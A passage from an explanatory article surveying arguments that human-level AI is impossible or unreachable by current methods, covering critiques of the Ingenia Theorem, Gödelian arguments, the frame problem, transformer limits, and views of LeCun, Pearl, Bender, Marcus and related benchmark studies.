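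He makes the same point with a puzzle called SAT, in which the task is to satisfy a list of conditions. For example, a host might be planning a dinner under conditions such as "Ann or Ben must come". SAT is NP-hard, but if no condition mentions more than two guests, the puzzle is tractable. If Ann stays away, Ben has to come, and if Ben comes, another condition may settle whether Carla does. A program can follow such chains to quickly find a guest list that works or discover that there isn't one. So it is a mistake to call a particular puzzle intractable just because SAT in general is NP-hard. Guerzhoy thinks that van Rooij's group made this mistake about human behaviour. He adds that nobody has shown human behaviour to be one of the tractable cases either.

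### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy thinks someone could conceivably prove a hardness result about human behaviour itself, if such a result is true, but he describes several barriers.

Nobody has defined the human distribution mathematically. A repaired reduction would have to turn every hard card problem into a problem about people, with human situations in place of the fronts of the cards and human responses in place of the backs. Without a definition, nobody can prove that the two problems match. Guerzhoy suggests that one could perhaps check this by observation, but the result would depend on evidence about people as well as mathematics.

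A defender might argue that no definition is needed because human behaviour is so varied that its distribution is "almost" arbitrary. Guerzhoy says that a proof of this would be highly interesting, but that the paper doesn't contain one. It is easy to name distributions that are quick to sample from but infeasible to learn. For example, the behaviour could be the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles a message into a short code and is designed to be infeasible to reverse. Nobody has shown that anything like this occurs naturally in human behaviour.

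A repaired proof would also need a precise definition of "human-like", and the theorem's present standard is probably too low. A program that answers everything with "I don't know" would, in a fair share of conversations, say something a person might say, while a program that prints random strings of letters almost never would. The first program therefore beats random guessing by a wide margin, which is all that AI-by-Learning requires, and it can be written without machine learning. The low standard makes the theorem more impressive when *D* can be any distribution, because even a poor imitation is then intractable to learn, but it makes the claim of intractability easier to refute when *D* is human behaviour. A repaired proof would have to set a higher standard and show that learning to meet it is intractable.

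The remaining barrier is inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Every method needs one. Suppose the cards in Perfect-vs-Chance have only three squares. There are eight possible fronts, and 256 ways to assign a cross or a circle to each. After a learner has seen seven of the eight cards, two assignments still fit, one with a cross on the last card and one with a circle. If all 256 were equally likely to begin with, no method could do better than guessing on the last card. The "no free lunch" theorems generalise this result, and imply that no learning method is better than any other across all possible problems.

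On a particular kind of problem, though, one method can be far better than another. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture. For a black-and-white picture, a detector that covers three by three pixels has nine adjustable numbers. A layer that instead connected every pixel of a 100-by-100 picture to each of 10,000 outputs would have 100 million. The convolutional design doesn't help with arbitrary data, but it suits photographs because an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears.

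Guerzhoy acknowledges that inductive biases play no direct part in the existing proof, which covers all methods whatever their biases. They would matter in a repaired proof, because anyone repairing it would have to show that every possible bias fails on one particular distribution. Taken literally, that requirement can't be met if, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, some algorithm produces human behaviour. A "learning method" that ignored its data and printed that algorithm would be very fast, and it would succeed as long as the algorithm fitted within the size limit.

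Nobody knows how to write such a method. It would be more sensible to claim that nobody can feasibly *find* a method whose biases suit human behaviour. A defender might say that the theorem covers this claim too, because Dr. Ingenia can use any means she likes, so all of AI research could be treated as one long learning procedure. But the theorem would then show only that AI research cannot succeed on every distribution, when it needs to succeed on only one.

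Guerzhoy allows that researchers may never discover good enough biases for AGI. He says only that nobody has proved mathematically that they won't, and he doubts that mathematics alone could settle the question. Following the philosopher David Hume, he thinks that learning from past cases works, to the extent that it does, because of contingent facts about our universe. Anyone who argues that such learning must fail for human behaviour therefore needs evidence about our universe. He has argued elsewhere that the history of physics provides some evidence on whether a machine with suitable biases could learn to predict physical processes.

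### Whether people with pen and paper supply the hard cases

Defenders of the theorem could give a better reply. Van Rooij and colleagues mention in passing that people aided by pen and paper can, in principle, compute anything computable. They say this to explain why Dr. Ingenia's programs should be powerful, but it also suggests an answer to the objection that the theorem's hard cases have nothing to do with people. If people can carry out any algorithm, they can carry out those that no one can feasibly learn from examples. For instance, a clerk could encrypt messages by hand with a secret key, and the messages and their encrypted versions would then be part of human behaviour.

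Guerzhoy anticipates this reply. He doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is so limited. They use pen and paper instead, which leaves a record of the intermediate steps. Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 may write down 282, which is 47 × 6, and 3,760, which is 47 × 80, before adding them to get 4,042. If the training data include this working, the learning problem may become much easier, because the learner can pick up a few simple steps and how they fit together rather than having to discover the whole procedure from questions and final answers.

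Leaving out the working would make the problem hard again, but Guerzhoy argues that the problem may then become unnatural. His example is the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a secret list of random digits only once. To encrypt 314 with the pad 859, a clerk adds the digits in each position and drops any tens. Three plus eight gives 1, one plus five gives 6, and four plus nine gives 3, so the result is 163. Someone who knows the message but not the pad has one chance in 1,000 of predicting the result, since every pad is equally likely. Earlier examples don't help, because each message uses new random digits.

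No machine could predict the clerk's output, however much data or computing power it had, but no other person could either. Failing at this task therefore doesn't place a machine below human level. Guerzhoy concludes that anyone can make learning impossible by removing the right information from the data. Repairing the proof this way would require showing that the unlearnable part of human behaviour is interesting in itself. He accepts that less extreme cases than the one-time pad may exist, but says that someone has to make the argument for them.

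Guerzhoy also questions whether the algorithms people carry out are as varied as the reply requires, since they may all be known algorithms or close relatives of known ones. He thinks the learning problem would very likely be tractable if the training data contained code for every one of them. He admits that no existing code produces human-like behaviour in general, and that no one has shown that such code can be written. His point applies to procedures such as encryption, which are too complex to reverse in practice but which programmers have usually already coded.

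The pen-and-paper reply has two further problems. The first is that people usually carry out an unfamiliar algorithm because someone has given them instructions. If the instructions are part of the situation, a learner needs the general skill of following them and doesn't have to work out each algorithm from examples of its results. The number of algorithms that people could carry out then no longer shows that learning is hard.

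The other problem is that AI-by-Learning measures success on average across situations. Suppose one situation in a million involves a secret cipher. A system that failed only in those situations would still behave acceptably 99.9999% of the time. So some unlearnable behaviour doesn't make the human distribution as a whole unlearnable, unless the hard cases are common or AGI requires success in every one of them.

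These answers deal with secret ciphers and written calculations, but ordinary thought may pose a more serious problem. Someone working with pen and paper has to choose to leave out the intermediate steps, whereas the steps of ordinary thought are nearly always missing, because people can't write down how they recognise a face or find the right word. If some important part of human thinking were as hard to work out from its results as a cipher is, examples of behaviour might never be enough to show how to reproduce it.

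Nobody has shown that any part of thinking is like this. Children provide some evidence against it, since they learn to speak largely from what other people say and do, without access to the thinking behind it. That evidence isn't decisive, because children may be born with inductive biases that engineers would have to find.

### Replies and other readings

Van Rooij and her co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. The June 2026 restatement of the theorem adds no new proof, so it still doesn't show that a result about arbitrary distributions applies to human behaviour.

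Other specialists in computational complexity do not seem to have published detailed assessments of the dispute either. In *AI and ML*, a message to the Humanist Discussion Group's email list, one reader reported being "unable to find a fault in that proof", but said they were not particularly comfortable with complexity theory. This is weak evidence, and it is compatible with the objection, because the reduction does work for arbitrary distributions. The problem is the step from that result to the paper's claim about human cognition.

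In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a workshop paper that sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke, Guerzhoy (2026) repeats that the proof establishes a different claim from the one in its headline. But he also credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their argument formally, which allowed him to locate the flaw. He thinks that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will probably demonstrate it before anyone formally proves that one is possible.

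Guerzhoy concedes that he hasn't proved the opposite of the theorem's conclusion either, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

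## Other formal arguments that exclude human-level AI

The Ingenia Theorem concerns how hard it is to learn human behaviour from data. Other arguments, some more than sixty years old, are meant to show that no computer could match people, however it was built, or that a particular kind of neural network could not.

In his workshop paper, Guerzhoy distinguishes five kinds of limit that such arguments rely on. He focuses on language models that produce text piece by piece, so he treats each argument as a claim about producing language as well as people do.

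| Kind of limit | Claim about human-level language | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No program can produce it, even with unlimited time | The argument from Gödel's theorem |
| Tractability | A program could produce it, but would take an unrealistic amount of time | The frame problem |
| Learnability | A fast program could produce it, but no model can learn to do so from a feasible amount of data | The Ingenia Theorem |
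| Capacity | No setting of the network's adjustable numbers would produce it | The limits of networks with one layer |
| Category | Producing it is not a matter of computation | Penrose's theory of consciousness |

For computability and tractability, he also separates arguments that a limit exists, which need a proof, from arguments that one may exist, which are conjectures.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

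The best-known argument that human thought is uncomputable comes from *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), by the philosopher Lucas. The physicist Roger Penrose revived it in books published in 1989 and 1994.

Both men start from a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of starting assumptions (axioms) and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, *G*, that amounts to "This sentence cannot be proved in this system." If the system proved *G*, it could also verify that this proof exists, and so prove that *G* is false, contradicting itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove *G*, and since that is what *G* states, *G* is true.

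Lucas argues as follows:

1. Any machine that works by definite rules corresponds to a formal system. Its built-in assumptions are the axioms, and its operations are the rules.
2. If the system is consistent and can handle simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce *G* as a truth.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true.
4. A person can therefore do something that the machine cannot. The same goes for every other machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

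An engineer could add *G* to the machine's axioms, but the resulting system would have a new unprovable sentence. Lucas shows that even a machine that kept adding such sentences automatically would have an unprovable sentence of its own. He accepts that machines may beat people at almost everything else, because a single difference is enough for his conclusion.

The weak point is the third step. Gödel's theorem shows only that *G* is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can generally prove that conditional statement too. People have an advantage only if they also know that the system is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, there is wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail, with the standard objection being that people cannot always tell whether a system is consistent. Even leading logicians have misjudged this.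 In 1932 Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the theorem would not apply to a system Church had designed, but two other logicians later proved that system inconsistent.

Lucas could reply that people only need to recognise the consistency of the system that supposedly describes their own minds. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to him that people might be *inconsistent* machines. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit such machines, because in standard logic a contradiction lets them prove anything, including *G*. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than policies, because people withdraw one of two contradictory statements when they notice the conflict, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything.

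This answer doesn't deal with contradictions that nobody has noticed. Lucas himself mentions that intuitive set theory had seemed to be common sense but turned out to be inconsistent. Mathematicians also accept faulty proofs. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* recounts, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody exposed the error until 1890.

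Penrose's 1994 version tries to derive a contradiction from the idea that a person is a formal system. Suppose that a system *F* captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, meaning it leads only to truths, so I know *F* is sound. It remains sound if I add the statement "I am *F*". I can therefore see the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system cannot prove that sentence, even though it is supposed to capture everything I can know on the assumption that I am *F*. Penrose concludes that no such *F* exists.

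The philosopher David Chalmers thought the most vulnerable step in Penrose's argument was the claim that a person knows their own reasoning is sound. Penrose replied that he meant only truths that mathematicians regard as unassailable, not every statement they make. Drew McDermott found the word "unassailable" too vague to support the argument.

Gödel concluded more cautiously from his theorem that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody could ever solve. He believed the first, but acknowledged that the theorem is compatible with both. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf later argued that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one.

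*Provability of Consistency* (2026) challenges the argument in a different way, by arguing that standard arithmetic can verify that its own derivations are free of contradiction, which is all that consistency originally meant. Arithmetic still cannot prove the stronger sentence that logicians have taken to express its consistency. If this is right, machines have no general inability to verify their own reliability, though Lucas could still point out that they cannot prove *G*.

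His argument and Penrose's both depend on the premise that human reasoning is consistent and that people can know this. Without that premise, Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that a machine that makes mistakes could not match mathematicians, who also make mistakes.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use similar logic to reach a narrower conclusion. One of their examples is an AI system that says whether a computer program will eventually stop, or answers "don't know". They construct a program that first runs the AI system on the program's own code. The program then runs forever if the system answers that it will stop, and stops at once if the system answers anything else.

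A system that never makes a false claim cannot answer that this program will stop, so the program does stop. People who trust the system, meaning they assume it never makes a false claim, can prove this in a few lines, but the system itself can never give the right answer. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time. They prove similar results for planning and for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

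The conclusion depends on a strict definition, under which a human-level system must be able to solve every instance of a task that some person can provably solve. People would not meet this definition either. Suppose a program asks Ann whether it will stop, runs forever if she says yes, and otherwise stops. If Ann never makes a false claim, and her colleagues assume this, they can prove that the program stops, but she cannot say so. It would be odd to conclude that Ann falls short of human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they are not trying to separate human reasoning from all possible AI.

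### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also claim that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, but they argue from the complexity of the brain. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out and criticises the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system.
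2. Such software requires a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves.
3. The neurocognitive system is a complex system, and mathematics cannot provide adequate predictive models of complex systems.
4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

In their sense of the term, a complex system's behaviour depends on more than its last one or two states, and averaging over time or space loses information about it. They add that the error in even an approximate model will grow exponentially. For example, an error of one part in a million that doubled every second would reach 100% in about 20 seconds. They regard fluid turbulence as one of the simplest complex systems, and human conversation as a far harder case, because each speaker acts on the intentions of the moment.

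Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, replies that this shows only a limit of present mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the kind of impossibility that Alan Turing proved for the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will stop. But they offer no such proof, and they often write of "existing" mathematics or "available" models. They do argue that better models would require a revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

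He also doubts that AGI needs a perfect model of the brain. People drive cars and hold conversations without predicting exactly what will happen. A self-driving car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if nobody could prove it safe. Engineers built steam engines, one of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples, without a complete mathematical analysis. An AI system would only have to fall within the range of human abilities, a much weaker requirement than reproducing a particular person's brain in detail.

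These replies argue that AGI is possible, not that current methods will reach it. Rapaport allows that Landgrebe and Smith may have shown that neural networks alone cannot reach AGI. In his view, the language models available when he wrote only appeared to reason and understand, and engineers would need to combine them with programs that use explicit rules.

Landgrebe and Smith also make a claim about learnability, that there is no distribution of conversations from which one could draw adequate training data. To support it, they would have to show that new conversations differ so much from old ones that learning from the old ones doesn't prepare a network well enough for the new ones. Their claim that human-level AI is impossible rests instead on the first premise, that only an emulation of the human neurocognitive system could have human-level intelligence.

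### The frame problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that computation cannot explain how people work out which of their many beliefs matter in a given situation. He drew on the frame problem, which began as a technical difficulty for AI researchers in the 1960s, who were using formal logic to describe the effects of actions. A program might have rules stating that painting a chair changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. It still could not infer that a red chair stays red when someone moves it, unless a programmer added a rule for that too. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, a program might need almost 100,000 such additional rules.

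Researchers have since found ways to express the general assumption that things stay the same unless there is reason to think otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

Fodor's version is much broader. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor’s Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, called it the "loosest and grandest" reinterpretation. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard has to update its belief about where the cup is and, if there was a spoon in the cup, about where the spoon is. It can ignore the date and the temperature. The difficulty is how it could know what to ignore without considering everything first.

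Which facts are relevant depends on the task, so telling the robot to consider only the relevant ones doesn't help. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is clear. Fodor held that any belief could turn out to be relevant to any other.

Examining every belief once would be tractable, but the work becomes intractable if the robot has to consider every combination of beliefs, since 100 beliefs have more than 10³⁰ combinations.

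A system can also draw on a large store of information without examining all of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins. But someone has to think of searching for those two words together, and Fodor asks how a machine would come up with such a connection.

People do not seem to solve the general frame problem either. Novice chess players overlook the consequences of their moves, even though they have all the information needed to foresee them. Guerzhoy notes that the general frame problem is intractable, but that Fodor doesn't claim people can always solve it exactly. He therefore classifies Fodor's argument as one that human-level language *may* be intractable. In a doctoral thesis, Deise (2008) argues that Fodor relies on a standard of rationality that nothing could satisfy and on a false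 description of how human minds work.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related objection in *So How Does the Mind Work?* He argues that Fodor models human reasoning on what the scientific community has achieved over millennia, which is very different from everyday common sense. If so, the gap between people and computers may be much smaller than Fodor supposed.

Fodor replied that human fallibility doesn't explain how people decide what to consider. They may use shortcuts, he argued, but a theory of the mind should explain what the shortcuts are and why they work so often. That is a fair demand to make of cognitive science, but a network could learn the shortcuts from examples even if nobody can state them. To show that human-level AI is intractable, the argument needs the premise that people solve the problem in its general form, and the evidence is against that.

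### Why so many arguments turn on learning

Guerzhoy reports that surprisingly many sceptical arguments reduce to claims about learnability, even when they seem to invoke a stronger limit. He argues that, because theorists have proved that sufficiently large neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, someone who says that a language model lacks a certain mechanism can seldom mean that no network could contain it. They more plausibly mean that training on text will not produce it. He interprets Yann LeCun's and Judea Pearl's doubts about language models this way, and the Ingenia Theorem as well.

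This finding partly reflects how Guerzhoy interprets the arguments. When a sceptic says that models lack some mechanism, Guerzhoy treats this by default as a claim about learning. But the sceptic might be making a claim about capacity, that no network of realistic size has room for the mechanism. The approximation theorems don't guarantee that such a network would be large enough.

Arguments from intractability and unlearnability usually assume that P and NP differ, or something similar. Guerzhoy sees a tension between this assumption and the existence of people. If the human mind is physical, a physical process on Earth produced it. If producing such minds is intractable, either the assumption is false or an exponentially unlikely event took place. He finds it easier to doubt the assumption.

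The dilemma is less strict than it looks, because evolution needed to succeed in only one case of limited size, which is compatible with intractability. Evolution also had billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms, so its success doesn't show that engineers can achieve the same result with realistic resources. But engineers have a vast record of what people say and do, which evolution lacked. The argument against learnability depends on the premise that training cannot extract enough from this record, and neither evolution nor the approximation theorems can settle whether that premise is true.

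### What a network can represent

If a network lacks the capacity for a task, no amount of training will help. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of such limits for single-layer perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. For example, these perceptrons cannot recognise when exactly one of two switches is on.

A perceptron of this kind gives the two switches weights *a* and *b*, adds up the weights of those that are on, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold, *t*. It must output no when both switches are off, so *t* cannot be below zero. It must output yes when either switch is on alone, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both switches are on. No choice of weights avoids this mistake, but a network with a second layer can do the task easily.

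Some arguments about language models assume that they share the limits of simpler systems, such as *n*-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. An *n*-gram model that can look back only ten symbols cannot reliably add two 20-digit numbers, because most of the digits are out of view. In 2021, Emily Bender and her colleagues introduced the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which Guerzhoy interprets as a comparison with *n*-gram models. He thinks such comparisons are arguably accurate early in training but become less so as models train for longer on more data, which would weaken arguments that rely on them.

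Theorists have also proved limits on what transformers, the networks behind current language models, can compute. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes every position in the text in parallel and can combine information from different positions. One pass therefore allows only a fixed number of rounds of combination, however long the input is. If the network stores its numbers with limited precision, it can provably solve in one pass only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve using components that count how many of their inputs are on.

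Most specialists expect that some simple step-by-step tasks lie outside this class. One example is working out where each of five cups ends up after a series of swaps, each between two cups. If the specialists are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this correctly in one pass for every possible number of swaps.

A transformer can perform more rounds of combination if it writes out intermediate steps. It can write down the order of the cups after each swap, then read that order and apply the next swap. A transformer with 50 layers performs 50 rounds in a single pass, so a thousand swaps, with at least one pass for each, allow at least 50,000 rounds. Theorists have also proved that a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time computation if it can write enough intermediate steps, with the number growing polynomially with the input size.

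Even the limit on a single pass may matter little for inputs of realistic length. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, reducing 1,000 swaps to one overall rearrangement in about ten rounds. The limit counts against human-level AI only if a system must answer in one pass, but companies already train their systems to write out intermediate steps. Whether training leads a system to the right steps is again a question about learning.

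### The claim that thinking is not computation

Penrose concluded from his version of Gödel's argument that the mind does something no ordinary computer can do. He proposed that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Critics objected that the brain is probably too warm and soft for quantum effects to influence its activity this way. Chalmers added that it is no easier to see why quantum processes should produce consciousness than why computation should.

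The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in a 2023 *New York Times* article that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking and that programs such as ChatGPT are not. Guerzhoy finds the passage vague, but thinks the most charitable reading is that a language model could not engage in moral thought, whatever text it produced. The article also suggested that such programs may misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to anyone. Asking a program what the sentence means would test that claim, but no output could show whether a program engages in real moral thought.

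An argument of this kind excludes AI that matches people's performance only with the further premise that no computational process could produce the same behaviour. Lucas tried to supply that premise by naming a task that no machine could do. But he allowed that a sufficiently complex artefact might stop behaving as the sum of its parts and answer Gödel's question correctly, though he thought this sounded implausible. If it happened, he would say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine.

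## Sceptics of current methods who offer no proof

Many researchers think AGI is possible but doubt that current methods will produce it. They name something that human minds have and AI systems lack, and argue that more training data won't supply it, though they don't claim to have proved this. Their arguments depend on how AI systems perform, so a prediction that looked sound in 2022 may have failed since.

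### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

Of the 475 people who took part, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Participants chose which topics to answer questions on, and about 55% answered those on reasoning, but only 31% answered those on embodied AI, such as robots. The 76% may therefore not represent all 475 people, let alone the whole field.

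Respondents could have read "scaling up" as giving the same kind of network more data and computing power, or as also including improvements such as better reinforcement learning. Someone who expected AGI to come from a modest change to today's methods could still have answered "unlikely".

Researchers also have no track record of predicting AGI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, and their forecasts vary greatly with the question. In a 2023 survey, the median researcher gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a similar survey a year earlier. Asking about the full automation of labour instead changed the median by more than 69 years. In 2025, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. One of these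 famous mathematical problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026.

AAAI's survey is therefore good evidence that most respondents had little faith in scaling in early 2025, but weak evidence that they were right. According to The Decoder, the 24 researchers who led the study also listed abilities that AI systems lacked, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events and causal reasoning. Some of the best-known sceptics have explained why they think training on data leaves these gaps.

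### LeCun on world models

Early in 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the field would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", or large language models (Fortune, 2025). By the Davos meeting a year later, he was saying that such models would never reach it.

He thinks they lack a world model, an internal simulation that predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to one's own actions. A waiter with a full tray can foresee that pushing a door with his elbow will spill the drinks, so he turns round and uses his back. In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed a system that would plan by trying out actions in a learned model before taking them.

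He thinks more text won't supply a world model, because writers leave out most of what everyone knows about the physical world. He often compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the child's eyes deliver two megabytes a second, they have delivered more than 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large model. He also doesn't think predicting every detail of a video is enough, since many details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, are unpredictable. He wants networks to predict a simplified description of what happens next.

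LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers because errors accumulate. If a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that all *T* tokens are right is *p*ᵀ. For 10,000 tokens, this is about 37% when *p* is 99.99%, and about 0.005% when *p* is 99.9%. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objects that such calculations assume a model can't recognise its own limitations and adapt to them. A model that can spot and correct its mistakes may finish a long task even if it makes many.

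LeCun's view would be hard to defend if a system trained mainly on text could plan well over long periods and handle unfamiliar physical situations as people do.

### Pearl on interventions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, argues that no amount of passive observation is enough by itself for a learner to work out what would happen if someone intervened.

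Suppose that doctors treat 100 mild and 100 severe cases of a disease, and give a new drug mostly to the severe cases:

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All cases | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

The drug helps both groups, but patients who took it recovered less often overall, because they were sicker to begin with. If the doctors had given it to everyone, 70% would have recovered, compared with 60% if they had given it to no one. In Pearl's notation, P(recovery | drug) is 58%, whereas P(recovery | do(drug)) is 70%. The "do" means someone sets the treatment instead of observing it.

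A learner that sees only who took the drug and who recovered will infer that the drug is harmful, and more records of the same kind will only strengthen that conclusion. To get the right answer, it needs either the information that severity affected both the treatment and the outcome or data from an experiment that assigns the drug at random. Pearl therefore places systems that only find patterns in data on the lowest rung of a "ladder of causation". The higher rungs are predicting the effects of actions and working out what would have happened if things had been different.

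His argument applies less neatly to language models, as he acknowledged in a 2023 interview with *Amstat News*. These models learn from texts by people who already understand causes, so they can pick up that drugs cure diseases without working it out from medical records. Reinforcement learning and tools also let a system act and observe the results. A system that could discover an unknown cause through its own experiments would count against the view that current methods cannot get beyond the first rung.

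### Bender and Koller on meaning

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as the link between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) imagines two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the other castaway meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world, and listening to more messages wouldn't change that.

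Guerzhoy separates two arguments in their paper. The first is that text alone can't teach a system enough about the world. Useful advice from a text-only system in a new kind of emergency would count against this argument. The second is that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", however well the system performs. He classifies this as a claim about categories, which no observation of a system's answers could refute.

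The octopus has overheard only two people, whereas a language model trains on survival manuals, hunting stories and biology textbooks, which describe bears and sticks in many different ways. The dispute is over whether these descriptions can make up for never having seen a bear.

Bender and Koller's second example bears more directly on current methods. They imagine training a system on Java programs without ever showing it what the programs do, and say it would be unfair to expect the system to predict their output. They accept that data linking language to something outside it could teach a system at least some meaning. Reinforcement learning now provides such a link for programming, because a checker can run the code a model writes. A suitable checker is much harder to build for most of what people talk about.

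### Marcus on generalisation, and the Apple puzzles

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to cases similar to their training examples but unreliably to cases that are not. A child who understands addition can add numbers of any length, given enough paper, but a network that has picked up a pattern from short sums may fail on longer ones. Marcus thinks the network lacks the ability to manipulate symbols, which lets a rule such as "carry the one" apply to any digits. More data covers more cases but can't cover every case, so he wants to combine networks with programs that use explicit rules. His view predicts that a network will fail on problems that follow familiar rules but are much longer or less common than its training examples.

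Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested a similar prediction in *The Illusion of Thinking*, using four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and ten take 1,023. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked its moves.

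The models that wrote out a chain of thought, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an advantage on puzzles of medium difficulty. But once the puzzles passed a certain size, every model's accuracy fell almost to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle made little difference.

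The number of moves alone didn't explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed an 11-move version of River Crossing, in which three actors and their agents share a small boat. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the result fits Marcus's view.

Lawsen, who credits the model Claude Opus with writing most of his reply, argues that the study mistook an inability to write out long answers for an inability to reason. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, which is more than the 64,000 the models could produce. But the models began to fail at around eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that they cut their answers short before reaching the limit, and quotes one that stopped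 "to avoid making this too long". This can't be the whole explanation, since the simulator also found wrong moves, in one case before the 50th move of a 12-disk puzzle.

His objection to the River Crossing results is stronger. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet the study counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests using only solvable versions, and models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

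In a few trials, Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the tower with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so this shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out step by step. That difference may not matter much for AGI, because companies now give their systems tools for running code, and few people could write out 255 moves without a mistake. The tests also used models from 2025, so they don't show where the systems of late 2026 would fail.

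### AI research as a test

Original research is a harder test than a puzzle with fixed rules, because a researcher has to plan over weeks, find out what causes what, and deal with problems that nobody has solved before.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports such a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip, without internet access, to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper on SDPO.

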